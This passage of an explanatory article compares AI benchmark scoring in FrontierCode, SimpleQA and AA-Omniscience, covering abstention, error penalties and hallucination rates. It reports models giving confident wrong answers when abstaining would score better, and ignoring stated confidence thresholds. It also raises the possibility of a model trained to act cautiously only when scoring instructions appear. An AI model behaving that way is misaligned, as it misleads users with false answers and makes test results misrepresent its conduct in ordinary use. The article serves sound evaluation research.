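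Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, keeps this method and sets larger tasks with 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that the prompt leaves unstated but a competent programmer would infer. If the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring piece of code, the agent should fix both. Cognition published these scores, among others, for the new version and its predecessor:

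| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The highest score since then is 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2, in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

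Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had advertised its model's 50% score on the older version. Cognition has a conflict of interest in grading its own model, but SWE-2 ranked lower on the new version, dropping from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared.

The benchmark takes a wider view of quality, but this makes it somewhat less objective. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the task is to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but the patch fails a blocker and scores 0 because it would break if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output. The objection is sensible, but nobody has made that change, and another maintainer might accept the patch. Lu and colleagues concede that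 designing such criteria is "inherently subjective". Writing them down in advance makes the grading more consistent than METR's maintainers were, but the criteria still reflect one maintainer's personal preferences.

Outsiders also have few ways to check the results. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, and its claim that the false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's rests on its own analysis. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

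### Better tests or a different scale

Better tests are the remedy for code that does the wrong thing. CodeStory's patch passed every test the benchmark ran, so a scale from 0 to 100 would have given it 100. One more test, with an imaginary point, exposes the error. With better tests, Yu and colleagues cut the leading system's count of solved tasks by 83 while keeping the pass/fail scale. FrontierCode's protection against wrong code comes from its blockers and the hours that maintainers spent on them, not from its weighted score, because the weights matter only for patches that have already cleared every blocker.

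Better tests can't determine the right behaviour when nobody has specified it. This may be common, since Wang and colleagues could not classify 51 of 77 patches. Wu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep such cases as uncertain instead of forcing them into pass or fail. Objections to style and design also need something other than a test. A weighted score is a reasonable way to record them, as long as readers know whose judgement it reflects.

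SWE-bench Verified and FrontierCode both give agents an incentive to submit something rather than nothing, and a different scale would also help with this problem. An agent that finds an issue ambiguous, leaves the code alone and explains why gets 0 on both benchmarks. An agent that submits a patch with a security hole gets 0 if the tests detect the hole, but may get full marks if they don't.

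## SimpleQA: a third grade and a stated price for errors

On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that declines a coding task gets the same 0 as one that tries and fails, because the only grades are pass and fail. A third grade is easier to add for short factual questions, since a reader can usually tell whether a reply contains an answer. SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers have since proposed deducting points for incorrect answers and telling the model the size of the deduction in advance.

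### Three grades

A typical SimpleQA question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", whose answer is Michio Sugeno. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had human annotators write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers matched. At least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, also had to get the question wrong. SimpleQA is hard by design, so its error rates are a poor guide to how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

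A model judge compares each reply with the stored answer. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. Replies like these would get the following grades:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | correct |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | incorrect |
| "Weghorst, and I think van Dijk too, but I'm not sure" | incorrect |
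| "I don't know" | not attempted |

The third reply shows that hedging doesn't affect the grade. Under its instructions, the judge marks a hedged statement as correct if it is true and incorrect if it is false. The grades therefore separate errors from abstentions, but not confident errors from hesitant ones.

The boundary between "incorrect" and "not attempted" is odd in places. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the reply "Malia" counts as "incorrect", but a reply that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other name counts as "not attempted". If the right number is 120,000, "113k" is "incorrect" and "more than 50k" is "not attempted", so a model could avoid being marked incorrect by giving vague answers.

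Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on only two. The stored answers are less reliable. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. For example, a question about the distance between two cities didn't specify driving or flying distance. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) corrected labels, removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics to produce *SimpleQA Verified*, a smaller set of 1,000 questions.

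### One number from three grades

People who compare models usually want a single score. Wei and colleagues combine two percentages: the share of all questions that the model got right, and the share it got right among those it attempted. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, it works out as:

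F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

System A from the first section, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong, has an F-score of 0.60. System B, with 55 right, 10 wrong and 35 abstentions, has 0.67. The F-score ranks the more cautious system higher, as most users probably would.

The F-score still encourages guessing, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They show that a model gains by answering whenever it is at least 50% sure, but the real threshold is lower. Attempting one more question, with probability p of being right, adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so the expected score rises whenever p is more than half the current F-score. System B therefore gains from any guess with a better than one-in-three chance of being right. A model with an F-score of 0.30 gains from any guess with a better than 15% chance, so the F-score encourages more guessing from models that know less.

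### Why guessing wins under binary grading

Plain accuracy has no such threshold at all. Let p be the probability that a model's best answer is right. Under binary grading the expected scores are:

- answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- abstaining: 0

Since p cannot be negative, abstaining never beats guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that abstaining is strictly worse than giving the most probable answer if there are finitely many plausible answers and at least one is right, whatever probabilities the model assigns to them. Those probabilities add up to at least 1, so the most probable answer must have some chance of being right. Even with no information about someone's birthday, a model has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point by naming a random date. OpenAI had earlier compared models with students who bluff in exams, writing "September 30" when they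 know only that something happened in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models will keep meeting questions they can't answer. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The researchers relate the errors it then produces to an easier task, in which it only has to classify statements as valid or not. Half of the statements in this task are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. They prove that:

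error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors, so V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. The remaining term depends on how well the model can distinguish valid statements from errors. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if every statement in the text is true.

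Later stages of training can teach a model to abstain on such questions. To see whether benchmarks would give credit for abstaining, Kalai and colleagues examined ten from influential leaderboards: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know" in their main score. The exception is WildBench, where a model judge scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an abstention may still score lower than a false answer.

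*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds the same in the older benchmarks MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. The first two are multiple-choice tests with four options, so random guessing earns 25%.

### Putting a price on errors

The usual remedy in human exams is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. The expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p)L. Answering pays when this is above zero:

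p − (1 − p)L > 0
p(1 + L) > L
p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A model that can estimate p accurately should answer when p is above t and abstain when p is below t.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | System A | System B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −0.35 | 0 |

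A penalty of 0 gives plain accuracy, and a penalty of 1 gives the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the net score that the public ranking AA-Omniscience uses. System B overtakes System A when the penalty for an error exceeds one-sixth of a point. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of one in seven, the success rate B would have had on the questions it declined (5 out of 35).

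A score below zero means the system would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. System B is right on about 85% of the questions it attempts, which is enough for a 75% threshold but not a 90% one.

Wei and colleagues suggested such a penalty in 2024 as a measure without the F-score's loophole. Applying it to their results reverses the F-score ranking of two now-old models. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and abstained on 35.0%. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, but with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it scores −0.23 and Claude scores −0.07.

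The penalty also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the stored answers. If 3% of SimpleQA's answers are faulty, a model that is always right could still be marked wrong on 3% of the questions. It would then score 0.97 on plain accuracy, 0.88 with a penalty of 3 and 0.70 with a penalty of 9. A tester who wants to use a high penalty therefore needs very accurate stored answers.

A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, answering has an expected score of p, so it scores better on average than abstaining when p is above t, as before. With a threshold of 75%, the scores for right, abstained and wrong are 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each gives 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the scale with a penalty of 3. The two versions always rank models in the same order, though a model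 may respond differently to them when they are stated in its prompt.

### Telling the model the price

Someone has to choose L, and the right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues note, but don't specify by how much. If the tester doesn't state the penalty, a model that estimates its own accuracy well may act on a different one and score lower than a model that happens to abstain about as often as the tester's penalty requires.

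Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For a threshold of 75%, they add an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below 75%, and they state that an abstention scores as 75% correct. For a threshold of 0, they instruct the model never to abstain and to make its best guess. In a closed rubric, the prompt contains only the question.

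An open rubric can separate what a model knows from how cautious it is. The researchers ran SimpleQA on o4-mini, which almost always answers, and GPT-5-mini, which often abstains:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

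On the bare questions, o4-mini's accuracy is almost five points higher than GPT-5-mini's. When both have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead. Like Systems A and B, the two models have about the same factual knowledge. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, scored lower on the bare questions because it declined questions that it mostly got wrong when it had to guess.

Epoch AI now in effect uses an open rubric with no penalty. According to its *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI began adding a few sentences to each question in August 2026, including "There's no penalty for being wrong". It chose the wording after trying nine versions on 12 models. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so their accuracy figures were hard to compare. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The scores are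 now a fairer measure of knowledge, but they no longer show whether a model would have admitted ignorance if allowed to.

### Four models and a consistency check

Developers are more likely to adopt a method that reduces false answers if it doesn't lower the model's benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would help with this, using a simple method as an example. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the model abstains.

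They ran this check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 with four leading models from late 2025. Each cell below shows the score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
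| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column of scores shows plain accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. For GPT-5, it removed about seven right answers per 100 questions but cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Under open rubrics, it raised every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

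The open rubric with no penalty forbids abstaining, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains in that rubric's column therefore come from a different method than the one that lowered plain accuracy.

With a penalty of 1, the check helped all four models even under closed rubrics, where the model isn't told that errors are subtracted. In most cases it helped more than when the rule was stated. Without the check, stating the rule improved the models' own decisions, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. When the check was used, stating the rule added only 0.02 to 0.05.

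The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence. They also caution against ranking the models by these figures, because they used default settings and did not adjust for cost.

### Do models follow the stated threshold?

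A model that abstains more when it sees an open rubric may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than following the threshold. To tell these apart, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) varied the wording and the threshold separately. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints answered short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule, with and without one more line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

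| Average share of abstentions | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when the stated penalty for errors was higher.

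A model's abstention rate can reasonably stay flat if the model thinks it has less than a 50% chance on nearly every question, since it should then abstain on those questions at any of these thresholds. Moon accepts that this fits most of the results with the extra line, where abstention was already too high to rise much. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in that format, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

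Another of Moon's tests doesn't require knowing the model's confidence in its answer. If that confidence stays the same, the model should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case. Some of this could be noise, or the stated threshold could itself change the model's confidence.

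Moon also showed each model its own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. The models only had to compare two numbers, which requires no self-knowledge. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. They did better, at 0.182, on an abstract version with no question or answer, so the presence of an actual answer seems to interfere with the comparison.

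Larger commercial models can be just as unresponsive to stated penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. A penalty of 100 means that a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The questions came from three benchmarks, and the models are usually wrong on the hardest, Humanity's Last Exam. Abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

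The form of the incentive may explain part of this. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, announced separate payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. After each abstention they made the model give its best guess, which showed what it had withheld. In one comparison, GPT-5 mini was told that a right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. Under these payoffs answering pays above a 70% chance of being right. The researchers then made one payoff at a time 100 times larger:

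| Payoffs (right, wrong, abstain) | Answering pays above | Would-be wrong answers withheld | Would-be right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1, −1, 40 | never | 78% | 68% |

Making the penalty for errors 100 times larger had almost no effect. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but GPT-5 mini still answered far too often, since it should never have answered when abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1. It seems to have treated the payoffs as a hint about what the user wanted rather than using them to calculate. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention matters more than the size of the reward, which would also explain why the small models reacted to the rule but not to its threshold.

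Simply letting models abstain also has uneven effects. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 0.2%. Their full method states the payoffs, asks for the model's confidence, and lists principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. With this method, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, compared with 97% answered and 53% of those wrong when it had no instructions.

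### Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

If prompts don't make a model follow the threshold, training might. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, one of the small open models, on questions with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 50%. It should have answered more at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training, but it answered only 17%. At 75% it answered 1%, and that share rose to over 93% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question.

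A version trained on four thresholds did better, and it answered less often as the threshold rose, but the same short sentence also stopped it from abstaining. In both models, the learned abstention depended on the wording of the training prompts.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (October 2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two approaches on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several replies to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They tried four versions, running each three times. The variations gave no consistent improvement, and the results differed a good deal between runs.

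They point to one difficulty with the method. Their score gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which is the earlier penalty scale multiplied by 1 − t. Training compares each reply with the average of the others in its group. If none of the replies is an abstention, a right answer always scores 1 more than a wrong one, so the threshold t cancels out. The model can therefore learn from the penalty for an error only when its replies to the same question include both answers and abstentions.

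The other approach left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Ordinary code then showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. The researchers compared this with a filter that used the original model's own estimate, adjusted using 500 questions with known answers. The figures below are for thresholds of 65% and 85%. Always abstaining would score 0.

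| | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| TriviaQA: filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA: selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open: filter | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open: selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the source of its training questions, the selector gave more answers than the filter and got fewer of them wrong. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, it still did better than the filter but worse than giving no answers at all. The test required an exact match with a stored answer, so it marked some correct replies wrong. A reviewer who checked 150 replies with help from ChatGPT found 40 such cases. Correcting them did not change the main findings.

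Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, as did Wang and colleagues in the RiskEval study. In Moon's version, code compared the threshold with the model's adjusted estimate of its own accuracy. Raising the threshold then did reduce how often the 12 checkpoints answered, from 46% of questions at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But an adjustment made on one set of questions could fail on another, as it had for Terven and colleagues.

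In RiskEval, code applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. At high penalties, this improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, but all ten stayed below zero. The difficulty is getting a confidence estimate that is accurate enough to compare with the threshold.

### Larger models and ordinary questions

Some evidence suggests that small models may simply be bad at following complicated instructions. Moon tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in three of the model families the larger version responded more to the threshold when given the probability. Moon also ran the four fully trained small models on SimpleQA Verified, and none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose.

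But large models also abstain too much or too little for the threshold they are given. In a study by Kumaran and colleagues that Moon cites, large models abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, yet GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. The leading models in the SimpleQA experiment answered too often at thresholds of 75% and 90%. Models may therefore become less likely to ignore the threshold altogether as they improve, but greater size had not corrected how much they abstain by early 2026. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026.

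A model that followed every stated threshold might still guess when nobody states one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one, so closed rubrics are closer to real use. They suggest that a closed rubric with penalties suited to each question could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, though assigning those penalties would be hard.

A developer could also train a model to be cautious only when the scoring instructions appear, much as Moon's trained model abstained only while the prompt kept its familiar form. Testers can guard against this by asking the same questions with and without the rule and applying the same penalty to both sets of answers. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt said that an error would lose a point, but 0.05 when the prompt contained only the question, as a user's might.

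## AA-Omniscience: subtracting wrong answers from right ones

The simplest error penalty takes off one point for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, has scored models this way since November 2025. Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, tests and ranks AI models. Along with the net score, it publishes each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate". Readers easily misunderstand the hallucination rate, because a model with a higher rate can give fewer wrong answers.

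### Writing and grading the questions

The original 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. They acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 may favour OpenAI's models.

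The models answer from memory, without web search. They are told to give only the answer, without explanation, and to make clear when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This prompt falls between Kalai and colleagues' open and closed rubrics, because models are told that an error is worse than an abstention, but not how much worse. It also leaves little room for hedging, so a wrong answer will usually be a bare name or number, and therefore a confident error.

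A model judge compares each reply with the stored answer and gives one of four grades. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, and the stored answer is 24.8:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | correct |
| "25" | partially correct |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | not attempted |

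The judge's instructions are not entirely consistent. They require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but one of their examples accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres. In another example, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then adds that it could have been either of two philosophers. The instructions count this as not attempted, so a model can offer two guesses without risking a penalty if it first says it doesn't know.

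### Three numbers from four grades

Let c be the number of correct replies, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, and let N be the total. Then:

- accuracy = c / N
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / N
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate divides the wrong answers by all the replies that were not correct. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Here are the results for Systems A and B, and for System Z, which declines everything:

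| | System A | System B | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% | 0% |
| Net score | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 40% | 15% | no answers |

System A's hallucination rate is 100% because it never abstains, although most of its answers are right. A system that answered 99 questions correctly and one wrongly would also have a rate of 100%.

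The unusual denominator has the advantage of making the hallucination rate less dependent on how many easy questions a benchmark contains. If a tester adds 100 easy questions and System B gets them all right, its net score rises from 45 to 72.5, but its hallucination rate stays at 22%. The rate isolates what a model does when it lacks the answer. It doesn't measure how often a user should expect a false answer, because that also depends on how much the model knows.

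### Why more knowledge can raise the rate

Suppose System B learns the answers to 25 of the 35 questions it declined and 2 of the 10 it got wrong. Its results go from 55 right, 10 wrong and 35 abstentions to 82 right, 8 wrong and 10 abstentions. It makes fewer errors, but its hallucination rate doubles from 22% to 44%, because most of the abstentions that kept the rate low have become right answers.

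In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference of 12 points is the share of questions it got wrong. Those wrong answers made up about 12/21 of the questions it didn't answer correctly, a hallucination rate of about 57%. The published figures are whole numbers, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, at 4%.

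A hallucination rate of 4% means that a model gets at most 4% of all questions wrong, so the two Gemini models made fewer errors than Fable 5.2, but they also gave fewer right answers. The hallucination rate alone doesn't show which models are better, because that depends on how much harm an error does.

LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can store far fewer facts than the leaders, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On the benchmark's first version, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1%. A model can get such a low rate just by declining nearly every question it can't answer. If a small model gave 3 right answers and 1 wrong one and declined the other 96 questions, its rate would be about 1%. Its net score would be 2, which describes the model much better.

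Some press coverage of the hallucination rate has been misleading. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Voss also reported that it answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which would put its wrong answers at no more than 2.3% of all questions. This misreading makes the model look only slightly worse than it is, but the error is much larger when the rate is high. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) called that model's 86% "shockingly high", and a reader could easily conclude that 86% of its answers were false, when the true figure was about 39%.

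Two reports on Gemini 4 Carbon appear to contradict each other. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls it the model "least likely to hallucinate". *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, lists a hallucination rate of 11%, up from Argon's 4%, among the model's drawbacks. The rate varies with the reasoning setting, which may explain part of the disagreement.

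### Version 1: November 2025 to October 2026

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that System Z would have come fourth, but add that no model came close to its strategy, since the highest abstention rate was 58%.

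Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it led because it answered more questions correctly. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a score of 33, and in August Claude Fable 5 was first with 43.

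The table compares some of the models tested on version 1. The share of wrong answers and a few of the other entries are calculated from the published figures, so they may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model and date of result | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
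| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 53% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 65% | 22% | 63% | 43 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 each got about 22% of the questions wrong, but Fable 5's hallucination rate was more than twice as high. Haiku had far more questions it couldn't answer, and it declined most of them. GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but made 12 fewer errors per 100 questions.

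GPT-5.5 was also the most accurate model in April, yet it came third on net score. For every 100 questions, it gave about 11 more right answers than Claude Opus 4.7 and 17 more wrong ones.

### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set on 27 October 2026 with a new version of 3,000 questions. The company removed saturated questions, which the leading models had stopped getting wrong, and the 600 it had published with version 1. It also added new questions and corrected ones that were ambiguous or had errors. Models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version, with a median drop of 0.6. The company warns in its methodology that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so the difference between 43 for Fable 5 and 67 for Fable 5.2 cannot be read as a gain of 24 points.

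Progress within version 1.1 is easier to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 led on the first day with a score of 48. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's model ahead a day later, and Fable 5.2 had reached 67 by early December.

Mistakes in the stored answers matter more as the leading models' error rates fall. Nobody has published an error rate for the stored answers in version 1.1. If 3% of them were faulty, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, up to a quarter of the 12% that Fable 5.2 got wrong could be the benchmark's mistakes.

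The company keeps most of the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and releases a sample for others to use. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, which shows that the sample is representative. If a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained on them.

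### What a penalty of one point assumes

The 50% threshold that comes with a one-point penalty is reasonable if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. AA-Omniscience applies the same penalty to wrong answers about software version numbers and about medicine, although users would usually want better than even odds before acting on a medical answer.

Jackson and colleagues have instead considered reducing the penalty, which they describe as harsh. They suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, mainly because a model that declined every question would score zero and, under the current penalty, rank high. Leading models now score far above zero, so this reason is much weaker.

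The choice between half a point and a full point can change the ranking. These are the approximate scores of two models from April under four penalties:

| Points lost per wrong answer | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 38.5 | 36 |
| 1 | 20 | 26 |
| 3 | −54 | −14 |

Opus 4.7 scores higher than GPT-5.5 once the penalty for an error exceeds about two-thirds of a point. Neither model suits a use that warrants a three-point penalty, unless something else filters its answers. With a nine-point penalty, even Fable 5.2 would score about −29 on the newer questions.

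Users can subtract the net score from the accuracy to get the percentage of wrong answers, then multiply that by whatever penalty fits their work. They can also calculate the percentage of wrong answers from the hallucination rate and the accuracy together, but not from the hallucination rate alone.

### Has the ranking changed what developers do?

Some developers' models have become much less prone to guess. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a hallucination rate on version 1 of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, which caution alone would not explain, because a model that guesses less loses some lucky guesses. Google's models had mostly guessed for years, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains partly to "lower hallucinations".

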